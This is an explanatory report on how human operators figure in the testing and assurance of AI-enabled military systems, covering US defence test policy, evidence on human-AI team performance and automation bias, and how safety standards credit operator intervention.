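# Human-system integration in the assurance of AI-enabled systems

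## The operator, the evaluations and the assurance case

Human-system integration (HSI) is the design, development and testing work that makes sure people can use, maintain and control a system effectively and safely. Armed forces applied it to cockpits and crew compartments long before they bought AI. An AI-enabled system uses AI for some or all of its operation, and the term includes its other components and the people who work with it. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can stop the system while it is operating, as distinct from those who maintain it, test it or command its use.

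Before an AI-enabled system goes into service, separate groups of specialists usually judge whether it is safe, whether people can use and sustain it, whether it withstands attack and whether its use is ethical. Each group has to assume something about the operator. A safety engineer may count on the operator to catch wrong answers, and a security tester on the same operator to recognise manipulated ones, though neither has checked that the operator has the time or knowledge to do so. Assurance is justified confidence that a system will do what its owners intend, within a stated scope and without unacceptable risk, and it depends on all of these assumptions. The fullest published documents on such testing come from the United States Department of Defense.

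### What human-system integration covers

DoD Instruction 5000.95 sets out US defence policy on HSI. Its definition, reproduced on the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page, treats HSI as both engineering and programme management and divides it into seven domains. (The Department of War is the newer name for the Department of Defense, and recent documents carry the prefix DoW.) Human factors engineering fits tasks, controls and displays to what people can perceive, remember and do. Manpower is the number of people the system needs, and personnel is the aptitude and experience they must bring. Training gives them the other skills and knowledge they need. Safety and occupational health covers injury and illness, force protection and survivability covers keeping the crew alive under attack, and habitability covers living and working conditions.

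The domains depend on one another, so much of the work is making trade-offs between them. If a cheaper display doesn't show how uncertain the software's output is, the training course has to be longer to compensate. If the service then shortens the course, it has to recruit more experienced people or put a second person on the shift.

Interface design is only part of the first domain. A system with an excellent screen can still fail if the unit has two people for a job that needs five. Human-machine teaming is also narrower than HSI, because it covers only humans and machines that pursue the same goal and coordinate their actions. It leaves out the mechanic who replaces the camera but never works alongside the AI. The National Academies' 2023 study of Air Force testing, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, emphasized HSI among the service's shortcomings.

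### The school bus

The Pentagon's 2024 framework for HSI testing of AI includes an example in which an operator misunderstands a classifier that works as its developers built it to. The classifier names the vehicles in a video and always returns its best guess, but the operator believes it can also answer "I don't know". When a school bus comes into view, the classifier labels it a personnel carrier.

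Many classifiers behave this way, and the arithmetic is simple. The software computes a score *z* for each class on a fixed list and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

It then always reports the class with the largest p, even if the list has no entry for school buses. With four classes on the list, that p may be barely above 0.25, and a display that shows only the label does not show this.

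An operator who knows this will treat the label as a lead to check. The operator in the example wrongly believes that the machine could have returned "I don't know", and concludes that because it did not, the label must be fairly reliable. The operator therefore treats a guess almost as confirmation. This may not be the operator's fault, since a vague manual or an earlier product with an "unknown" label could have created the false belief.

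### How defence testers divide the work

Developmental testing is meant to find problems while engineers can still change the design. It measures the system against the contract and a set of key performance figures. Operational testing, as the National Academies describe it, measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the environment where they will use it. The rules for operational testing are stricter, and under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), testers need trained operators, a system representative of the one that will go into production or the field, and realistic conditions that include the expected threats.

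A developmental test might show that the classifier names 95 per cent of the vehicles in a test set correctly. What the operator does about the other five per cent will come out only when somebody puts operators in the test. This need not wait for the operational phase, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, urges them to examine HSI and calibrated trust early, to avoid costly rework. (Trust is calibrated when the operator relies on the system where it performs well and not where it performs badly.)

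Operational testers reach separate findings on effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and on lethality for weapons. The classifier is effective if units that have it find the vehicles they need to find. Operational suitability is how well the people who will have a system can use, support and sustain it in service, including an ordinary crew on a night shift with the training and spare parts they actually receive. A classifier can be effective when expert analysts use it but unsuitable for the unit that receives it. Survivability is whether the system keeps working when an enemy shoots at it, jams its link or tampers with its data. The HSI domain also called survivability is about the crew.

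### Four evaluations of one operator

Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do, to whom, and what would prevent it. They normally work for the programme manager, who runs the purchase, and their findings go to the official who must accept the remaining risk before people work with the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, also requires the test strategy to include a plan for evaluating safety in critical AI functions. In the school bus example, a safety engineer would start from what happens after the label. If a unit may fire on personnel carriers, the engineer would ask whether anyone besides this operator looks at the picture first.

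HSI is usually assessed in the suitability evaluation. Each military service's operational test agency runs this evaluation, and the results inform decisions to buy a system in quantity or to field it. For programmes on a central oversight list, a Pentagon office called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also reviews the testing and issues an independent report. Under the manual, the agencies must examine, among other things, whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether their instructions are adequate. A suitability tester would therefore want to know what the course and the display had taught this operator about unfamiliar vehicles.

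Security testers want to know whether an adversary could make the system fail or mislead its users, and whether the mission would survive. Their tests must include data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to build or check a model, and evasion, which deceives the finished model through its inputs. The findings inform the judgement on survivability and go to the official who authorises the system to run on defence networks. Could the bus operator distinguish a deliberate disguise from an ordinary wrong guess, and to whom would they report it? An operator who expects the system to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain has little reason to suspect either when it gives a definite answer.

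Ethical evaluation concerns who exercises judgement, who answers for the result and who can stop the machine. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on the department's ethical principles for AI, and the test agencies then evaluate each system against them. For autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review the system before development and again before fielding. An evaluator would ask whether the operator in the example had exercised any judgement at all. A person who approves a label believing that the machine would have flagged any uncertainty takes responsibility for the decision without essential information about whether the label is reliable.

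The manual lists ethics, safety, security and human-machine integration together as inputs to the judgement of effectiveness and suitability. But the contents it prescribes for a test strategy include separate items for human-machine teaming, the ethical principles and safety, and no item for checking that they all assume the same operator. The answers to the four questions about the school bus depend largely on what the operator thinks a label means. Four teams could each collect that information separately, or each assume that another team has it.

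### An assurance case in miniature

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. If the claim is that the system is safe, engineers call the argument a safety case. The writers of an assurance case must explain how the evidence supports the claim, which test reports often leave readers to work out.

A small invented one for the classifier could run as follows.

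- **Claim:** at least 80 per cent of operators who have finished the course know that the classifier always returns a label, even for a vehicle it has never seen.
- **Evidence:** a month after the course, testers pick 20 of these operators at random and ask what the screen will show for an unfamiliar vehicle. All 20 answer correctly.
- **Argument:** if a share *q* of all the operators held the wrong belief, the chance of 20 correct answers would be (1 − q) to the power 20. That chance falls below 5 per cent once q exceeds about 14 per cent. So, at 95 per cent confidence, at least 86 per cent of operators know the fact, which is more than the claim needs.

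Even with a perfect score, then, about one operator in seven could be wrong. A critic can also raise defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence or the step between them. For example, the 20 operators who knew the answer in a quiet room might forget it while watching six video feeds. The developer may also have since added an "unknown" label, which would make the course wrong. The claim is also modest, because operators can know that the machine guesses and still fail to spot the bus.

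### The US rules in December 2026

The Department of War publishes its binding documents in three official lists: *DoW Directives*, *DoW Issuances* (for instructions), and *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The six documents that matter most for the operator had no amendments listed on the dates in the last column.

| Document | Subject | Issued | No amendment as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in weapon systems | 25 January 2023 | 13 August 2026 |
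| Instruction 5000.89 | Test and evaluation in general | 19 November 2020 | 5 September 2026 |
| Instruction 5000.95 | Human systems integration | 1 April 2022 | 5 September 2026 |
| Instruction 5000.98 | Operational and live fire testing | 9 December 2024 | 5 September 2026 |
| Manual 5000.101 | The same, for AI-enabled and autonomous systems | 9 December 2024 | 11 July 2026 |
| Manual 5000.103 | Cyber developmental testing | 25 February 2026 | 11 July 2026 |

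Instruction 5000.98 replaced the operational part of Instruction 5000.89. The rest of 5000.89 remains in force, and the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) draws part of its authority from it. Directive 3000.09 is the document most likely to have changed since the date in the table. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11*, a brief on a vendor's website, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive. That deadline fell around 3 September, three weeks after the table's date, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version.

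Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, which leaves a large gap. The manual covers the vehicle classifier but not a language model that writes a summary of the same video. The language model would go through operational testing under the general instruction, without the AI-specific procedures. The boundary is also unclear, because testers working under the manual must plan for hallucinations, a fault that the glossary defines in terms of generated content.

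### The state of the test office

DOT&E, which issued both 5000.98 and 5000.101, has since shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order provided for 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and Hegseth justified it by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions.

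The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the results a year later. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office had by then regained about a quarter of the posts it lost. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO found that several factors contributed to the cut. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach units with undocumented operational shortfalls. This is their forecast rather than a count of missed defects, though they are the people best placed to make it.

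The length of the list directly affects AI-enabled systems because, under Manual 5000.101, DOT&E must approve any exception to the procedures for a programme on the list. A programme off the list must still follow the manual, but DOT&E neither approves its exceptions nor reports on it independently. In a separate review, GAO made thirteen recommendations, including that the department rewrite its test policies to require, among other things, continuing input from end users. The department agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

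Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Researchers outside the department have therefore lost the easiest way to look up how operators fared in its tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had already called the cuts "costly and reckless" in a letter of 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts save money.

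## Why testing the AI alone does not show how people will perform with it

The vehicle classifier scored 95 per cent in testing, but the test left out the operator, who decides what to do about each label. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, mostly outside defence. On average, people in these experiments did better with the AI than without it, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

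### Three quantities and two comparisons

An experiment of this kind can measure three things on the same set of cases: the share that people get right unaided (H), the share that the AI gets right alone (A), and the share that they get right together (T). If T is higher than H, the AI has helped people. If T is higher than both H and A, people and the AI have done better together than either did alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the first result human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy.

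Every case of synergy is also a case of augmentation, but not the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same across different tasks.

| Task | Human alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Together (T) | Gain over the human | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
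| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI scored 73 per cent on both tasks, so someone who tested only the AI would have had no reason to expect that people using it would score 69 per cent on the hotel task and 90 per cent on the other. The hotel result would also look good in a report that left out the AI's own score, because people improved by 14 points with the AI, even though they still scored 4 points lower than the AI did alone.

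Which comparison matters depends on the decision. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, comparing the person using the AI with the person working alone shows how much the tool helps. If a programme keeps a person in the loop because this is supposed to make the results more accurate, it needs to compare the person using the AI with the AI alone.

### What the averages show

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the different measures on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 above humans alone but 0.23 below the better of the human or the AI working alone. The pairs scored 0.54 below the AI when the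 AI was the stronger partner, and 0.46 above the human when the human was stronger. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the newer evidence shows the same pattern. There had been some reason to hope that the shortfall would disappear, because *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above humans alone but 0.35 below the better of the human or the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52 below). Leaving out the outliers shrinks the shortfall to 0.20.

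Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that people improved with AI, but not whether they added anything to what the AI could do alone. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some entries are probably wrong, though the overall pattern matches the one the team found by hand two years earlier.

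Neither average can reliably predict the result for a particular system, because more than 90 per cent of the variation among the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Reviews confined to medicine also report mixed results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 clinical studies, found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

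### When the user's words change the AI's answer

The vehicle classifier receives the same video whoever is watching, but a language model's answer depends on what the user types. Involving a person therefore changes even the AI's part of the work.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the full scenario directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than both the models alone and the control group.

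The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, depending on the model, but in roughly half of those the user's final answer did not include it. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with users simulated by a language model. The models scored better with simulated users than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Simulated users may therefore be a poor substitute for real operators when a test programme is short of them.

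*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations. In the main study, 650 paid online participants answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Across questions, the AI's accuracy alone had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it, when it would have been around 0.9 if the two had measured the same thing. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama. A buyer who compared only the models' solo scores would overestimate how much better people would perform with GPT-4o.

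The same data also provide some of the best evidence for pairing people with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the answers of 667 participants, who had scored 55.5 per cent alone. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, although Llama alone scored only 39 per cent. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and people with GPT-4o beat the 71 per cent that GPT-4o scored alone. But Chang and colleagues found that people with GPT-4o did worse in mathematics than GPT-4o alone when the model could answer in free text instead of a single letter. Whether people with AI outperform the AI alone can therefore depend on the subject and on how testers put the questions to the AI.

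Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working alone and skill at working with the AI are partly separate. At least 38 per cent of the variation in people's skill with the AI could not be predicted from their skill without it. A service that picks operators by their unaided scores may therefore pass over some of those who would do best with the AI.

### Trained professionals and wrong advice

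Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Doctors show this bias, even those who have had lessons on the weaknesses of AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and they were free to ignore the AI. Half saw ChatGPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9 per cent with the original advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the average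 drop on those was about 28 points. The trial had no unaided group, so it measures the harm done by bad advice but not whether physicians did better with the AI than without it.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews in detail, produced much larger drops. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

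Professionals can also benefit too little from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised physicians to work with or without a language model. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, there were 50 physicians, and those with the model scored 76 per cent while those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. Novices may have more to gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without one.

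The way an AI's output is displayed can change how people perform, even when the AI stays the same. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, and its recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a light can help only where the other models do not make the same mistake.

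### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built planning tools in a week or two. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, tried the tools in simulated combat.

In the first experiment, in April, the battle managers worked through a scenario unaided and then worked through similar ones with the tools. Average decision time fell by a factor of seven, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions, according to initial Air Force results in AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. Because the unaided phase came first, practice may account for part of the gain. The second experiment, in July, compared teams with and without tools at matching weapons to targets. The Department of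 War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds with about the same accuracy as people.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third, in September, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. These figures measure the tool alone (A) and people alone (H), but not people using the tool (T), even though the tools are meant to help a planner who still makes the decision. One participant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Only T would reflect the time planners spend on the remaining fifth and the mistakes they make or miss while doing it.

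The comparison between people and machines was also uneven. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The participants also lacked the classified networks and data they normally use. The company with the 97 per cent score had reformatted every spreadsheet in the briefing package so that its software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

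Later events have moved closer to the comparison testers need. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force Research Laboratory describes assessing runs with and without the companies' tools. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund again described faster decisions after a related experiment in May 2026, though the data analysis was still under way. Speed is easier to measure than the quality of a decision, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone caught a bad plan.

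### Why pairs fall short

Suppose that an operator has an opinion on each case and either keeps it or switches to the AI's answer. The gain from the AI is then:

T − H = P(human wrong, AI right) × *a* − P(human right, AI wrong) × *b*

Here the operator accepts a share *a* of the AI's good corrections and a share *b* of its bad ones. An ideal operator has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. An operator who accepts everything has *a* = *b* = 1 and gets the same score as the AI.

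If the human's and the AI's errors in the hotel task were independent, the AI could correct the human in about 33 per cent of cases and mislead the human in about 15 per cent. Accepting all of the AI's advice would then have raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the participants gained 14. In the bird task, the same assumption gives about 14 and 22 per cent, so accepting all the advice would have lowered accuracy by 8 points. The participants gained 9, so they must have rejected most of the bad advice.

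Correlated errors reduce the first term because they leave the AI with fewer good corrections to offer. If the bird-watchers had gone wrong only on pictures that the AI also got wrong, they would have had no good corrections to accept and could not have gained from its help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the reverse case. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models did best because the two make different errors, which tend to cancel out. The clinical studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together, even though the value of different errors seems to favor hiding the AI's answer until the operator has formed a view.

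Misplaced reliance means a low *a*, a high *b* or both. Riedl and Weidmann examined it in a second dataset, in which 1,621 people received written AI advice with explanations but could not ask questions. The vehicle classifier's advice is also one-way. On every item that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain available to someone who always knew which answer to trust. They also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann therefore expect individual accuracy to change with the AI's error rate, so a joint score measured before a software update may not hold after it.

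An AI can also produce more output than a person has time to check. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly 17 hours to look through 6,000 solutions, so the planner has to trust the ranking or look at only a handful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes in its review of medical training that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

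Loss of practice would lower H itself. An operator who accepts nearly every label for a year identifies few vehicles unaided, and may be worse at it when the classifier fails. This is plausible, but the experiments described here can't confirm it because participants used the tool for only an hour or two, which is too short for a skill to fade. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates do not establish effects on skill retention.

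### From the laboratory to a trained crew

Unlike most of these participants, a military crew trains on one system for months, follows procedures and often has a second person to ask. Many experiments use online crowdworkers, who benefited less from AI than other participants in the 2026 meta-analysis, so the averages may understate what a crew could gain. But a crew also works tired, with several feeds running, and the radiologists' results suggest that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

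The tasks are artificial too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in medicine give doctors a complete written case. Its own experiment gave physicians AI suggestions during live simulated consultations, while they were still gathering information, and also found signs of overreliance. The physicians' trials planted errors in half of the cases and the mammogram study in 12 of 40, far more than a service would accept in a fielded product. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so an operator whose classifier is wrong one time in twenty might be less alert than these doctors.

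Small changes in the work can matter as much as changes in the people. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, varying the surroundings and the human's role, such as approving the AI's classifications or taking over the uncertain ones. Changing only the human's role altered the results significantly, even though the AI's own performance stayed constant. Enlarging the map also changed how well some arrangements performed relative to others. The simulated humans followed programmed rules, so the effects may differ in size with real crews. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a result from one arrangement holds for another.

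The laboratory evidence therefore shows what can go wrong but does not reliably predict how often it will. A programme that needs a figure for T has to measure it with its own operators and display, using realistic errors.

### When the AI is better alone

As AI overtakes people on more tasks, the usual reason for adding an operator gets weaker. Suppose the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the classifier about 83 per cent of the time. An operator who overrules it without special knowledge will usually make the result worse, and both meta-analyses suggest that this is the typical outcome.

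Some designers may respond by removing the person or by dividing the work between the person and the AI. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of subtasks, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons, though other features of those experiments could explain the link.

The case for an operator then rests mainly on situations where the AI is weak. An overall score of 95 per cent applies to vehicles like those in the test set, which may not include a school bus, though almost any adult can recognise one. The human is the stronger partner in such cases, and the 2024 results suggest that pairing the two can improve performance there even if the operator lowers the average elsewhere. Testers should therefore report T separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Policy may also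 require an operator for reasons unrelated to average accuracy.

Better AI makes the operator's contribution harder to measure. Testers need about 600 cases to watch operators respond to 30 natural errors if the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 30,000 if it is wrong 0.1 per cent. They can plant errors instead, but operators who meet an error every few minutes may be more watchful than they would be in service. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with the better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

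## The operator as a cause of hazards and as a safeguard

Safety engineers treat the operator as both a cause of hazards and a safeguard. An operator can start an accident by misreading a display or ignoring an alarm, but may also notice a fault and stop the machine.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, told the Senate that the large majority of the country's 36,560 road deaths in 2018 could be directly linked to human error. Yet companies that test self-driving cars have put a person behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. Engineers who rely on that person have to explain why people who are prone to error when driving will supervise the software dependably.

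### Rating a hazard

US defence programmes rate hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unintentional event that causes death, injury, illness or damage. Engineers look for hazards in hardware, in software and wherever people interact with either, and they must consider what users know and can do. They then give each hazard a severity and a probability.

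A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps do less harm. Probability ratings run from frequent to improbable, and "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Severity and probability together give a level of risk.

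| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If a unit fired on a school bus because the classifier had labelled it a personnel carrier, the mishap would be catastrophic. An operator who checks the labels makes this less likely and might lower the risk from High to Serious or Medium. Even the most reliable operator can't lower it to Low, because the risk matrix has no Low cell for catastrophic mishaps. The standard also has a sixth probability level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist, but it forbids engineers to claim this level on the basis of training or warnings. If the remaining risk is Serious or High,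 a user representative must formally agree before an official accepts it.

### The order of preference among mitigations

Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can. If they can't, they work down the standard's list of kinds of measures, ordered from most to least effective. The classifier examples here are invented.

1. Choose a design without the hazard, for example by keeping the labels out of firing decisions altogether.
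2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, for example by adding an "unknown" label.
3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the sequence, such as a lock that blocks a firing request until a second sensor agrees.
4. Add a warning device, such as an alert when the classifier's top score is low.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Warnings, procedures and training work only if people respond to them correctly. A rule that the operator must check every label is a procedure, so the standard ranks it last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on warnings, procedures and training alone.

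Engineers must also validate that each measure they choose is effective. But they may do so by "appropriate analysis, testing, demonstration, or inspection", so if the measure is a check by an operator, a programme could meet this requirement by analysis alone, without having an operator perform the check.

### Taking credit for a person who can intervene

Engineers can often estimate how frequently a mechanical part fails from its history. The standard rules this out for software, so engineers instead assess how much control the software exercises. They place each function in one of five categories, which depend largely on whether a person or another safeguard can step in. The category and the severity together give a criticality index, which sets the minimum amount of checking. The table shows the index for the two worst severities.

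| Category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 |
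| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1 the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, at index 3 it need not analyse the design either, and at index 4 it need only run safety-specific tests. A programme that skips the work for index 1 must record the software's contribution as a High risk, which an official must then accept or have reduced.

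Designers can reduce the safety analysis required for software by taking credit for human intervention. If a critical mishap is possible and the designer can show that a person must complete each command, the software may move from category 1 to category 3, and nobody has to analyse its code or design for safety. If the assumption about the operator is wrong, the programme has neither the human safeguard nor the safety analysis.

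Category 3's requirement for independent backups is demanding. To question the classifier's label, an operator needs independent information, such as the video, and time to look at it. Category 4 covers software that gives people "safety-related" information, a term that the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. A label that could lead to a death doesn't fit that description, even though the matrix has a cell for Category 4 software at that severity.

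For displays in category 2, the standard assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator can at best respond just in time. The wording is probably a drafting slip, but it matters because the operator is useful only with enough time to respond.

A revision could correct it, but none seems to have appeared. In 2021 the Department of Defense set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that specialists had found 62 gaps, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. By then the department had issued Change 1, which carried out part of its plan to reduce civilian harm. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue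 entry, lists Change 1 as the current version, and a safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still cites it. The ratings and categories here follow the 2012 text.

### Controllability in road vehicles

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, car makers must rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter. The controllability rating records their assumption about how likely the driver, or someone else involved, is to avoid the harm. In class C1 at least 99 per cent of people could do so, in C2 at least 90 per cent, and in C3 fewer than 90 per cent.

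The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. An event with the highest severity and exposure gets level D if its controllability is C3, level C if it is C2 and level B if it is C1. Each step up in the driver's assumed ability to control the event therefore lowers the requirement by one level.

The percentages make the credit testable in principle. By the same reasoning as for the 20 operators in the miniature assurance case, 29 test drivers in a row would have to succeed to show 90 per cent controllability with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 to show 99 per cent. Few programmes are likely to put 299 people through a simulated emergency for a single hazard, so a C1 rating will often be based on judgement.

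*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using ISO 26262, the car standard, in military programmes because MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which mitigation suits which level of risk. ISO 26262 has two limits when applied to AI. First, it deals with malfunctions, and the mislabelled school bus did not come from one. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards in systems that work as designed but not well enough. Second, a controllability figure measured on people who are driving may overstate how well people can control a car after half an hour of watching software drive it.

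### How many errors get past the operator

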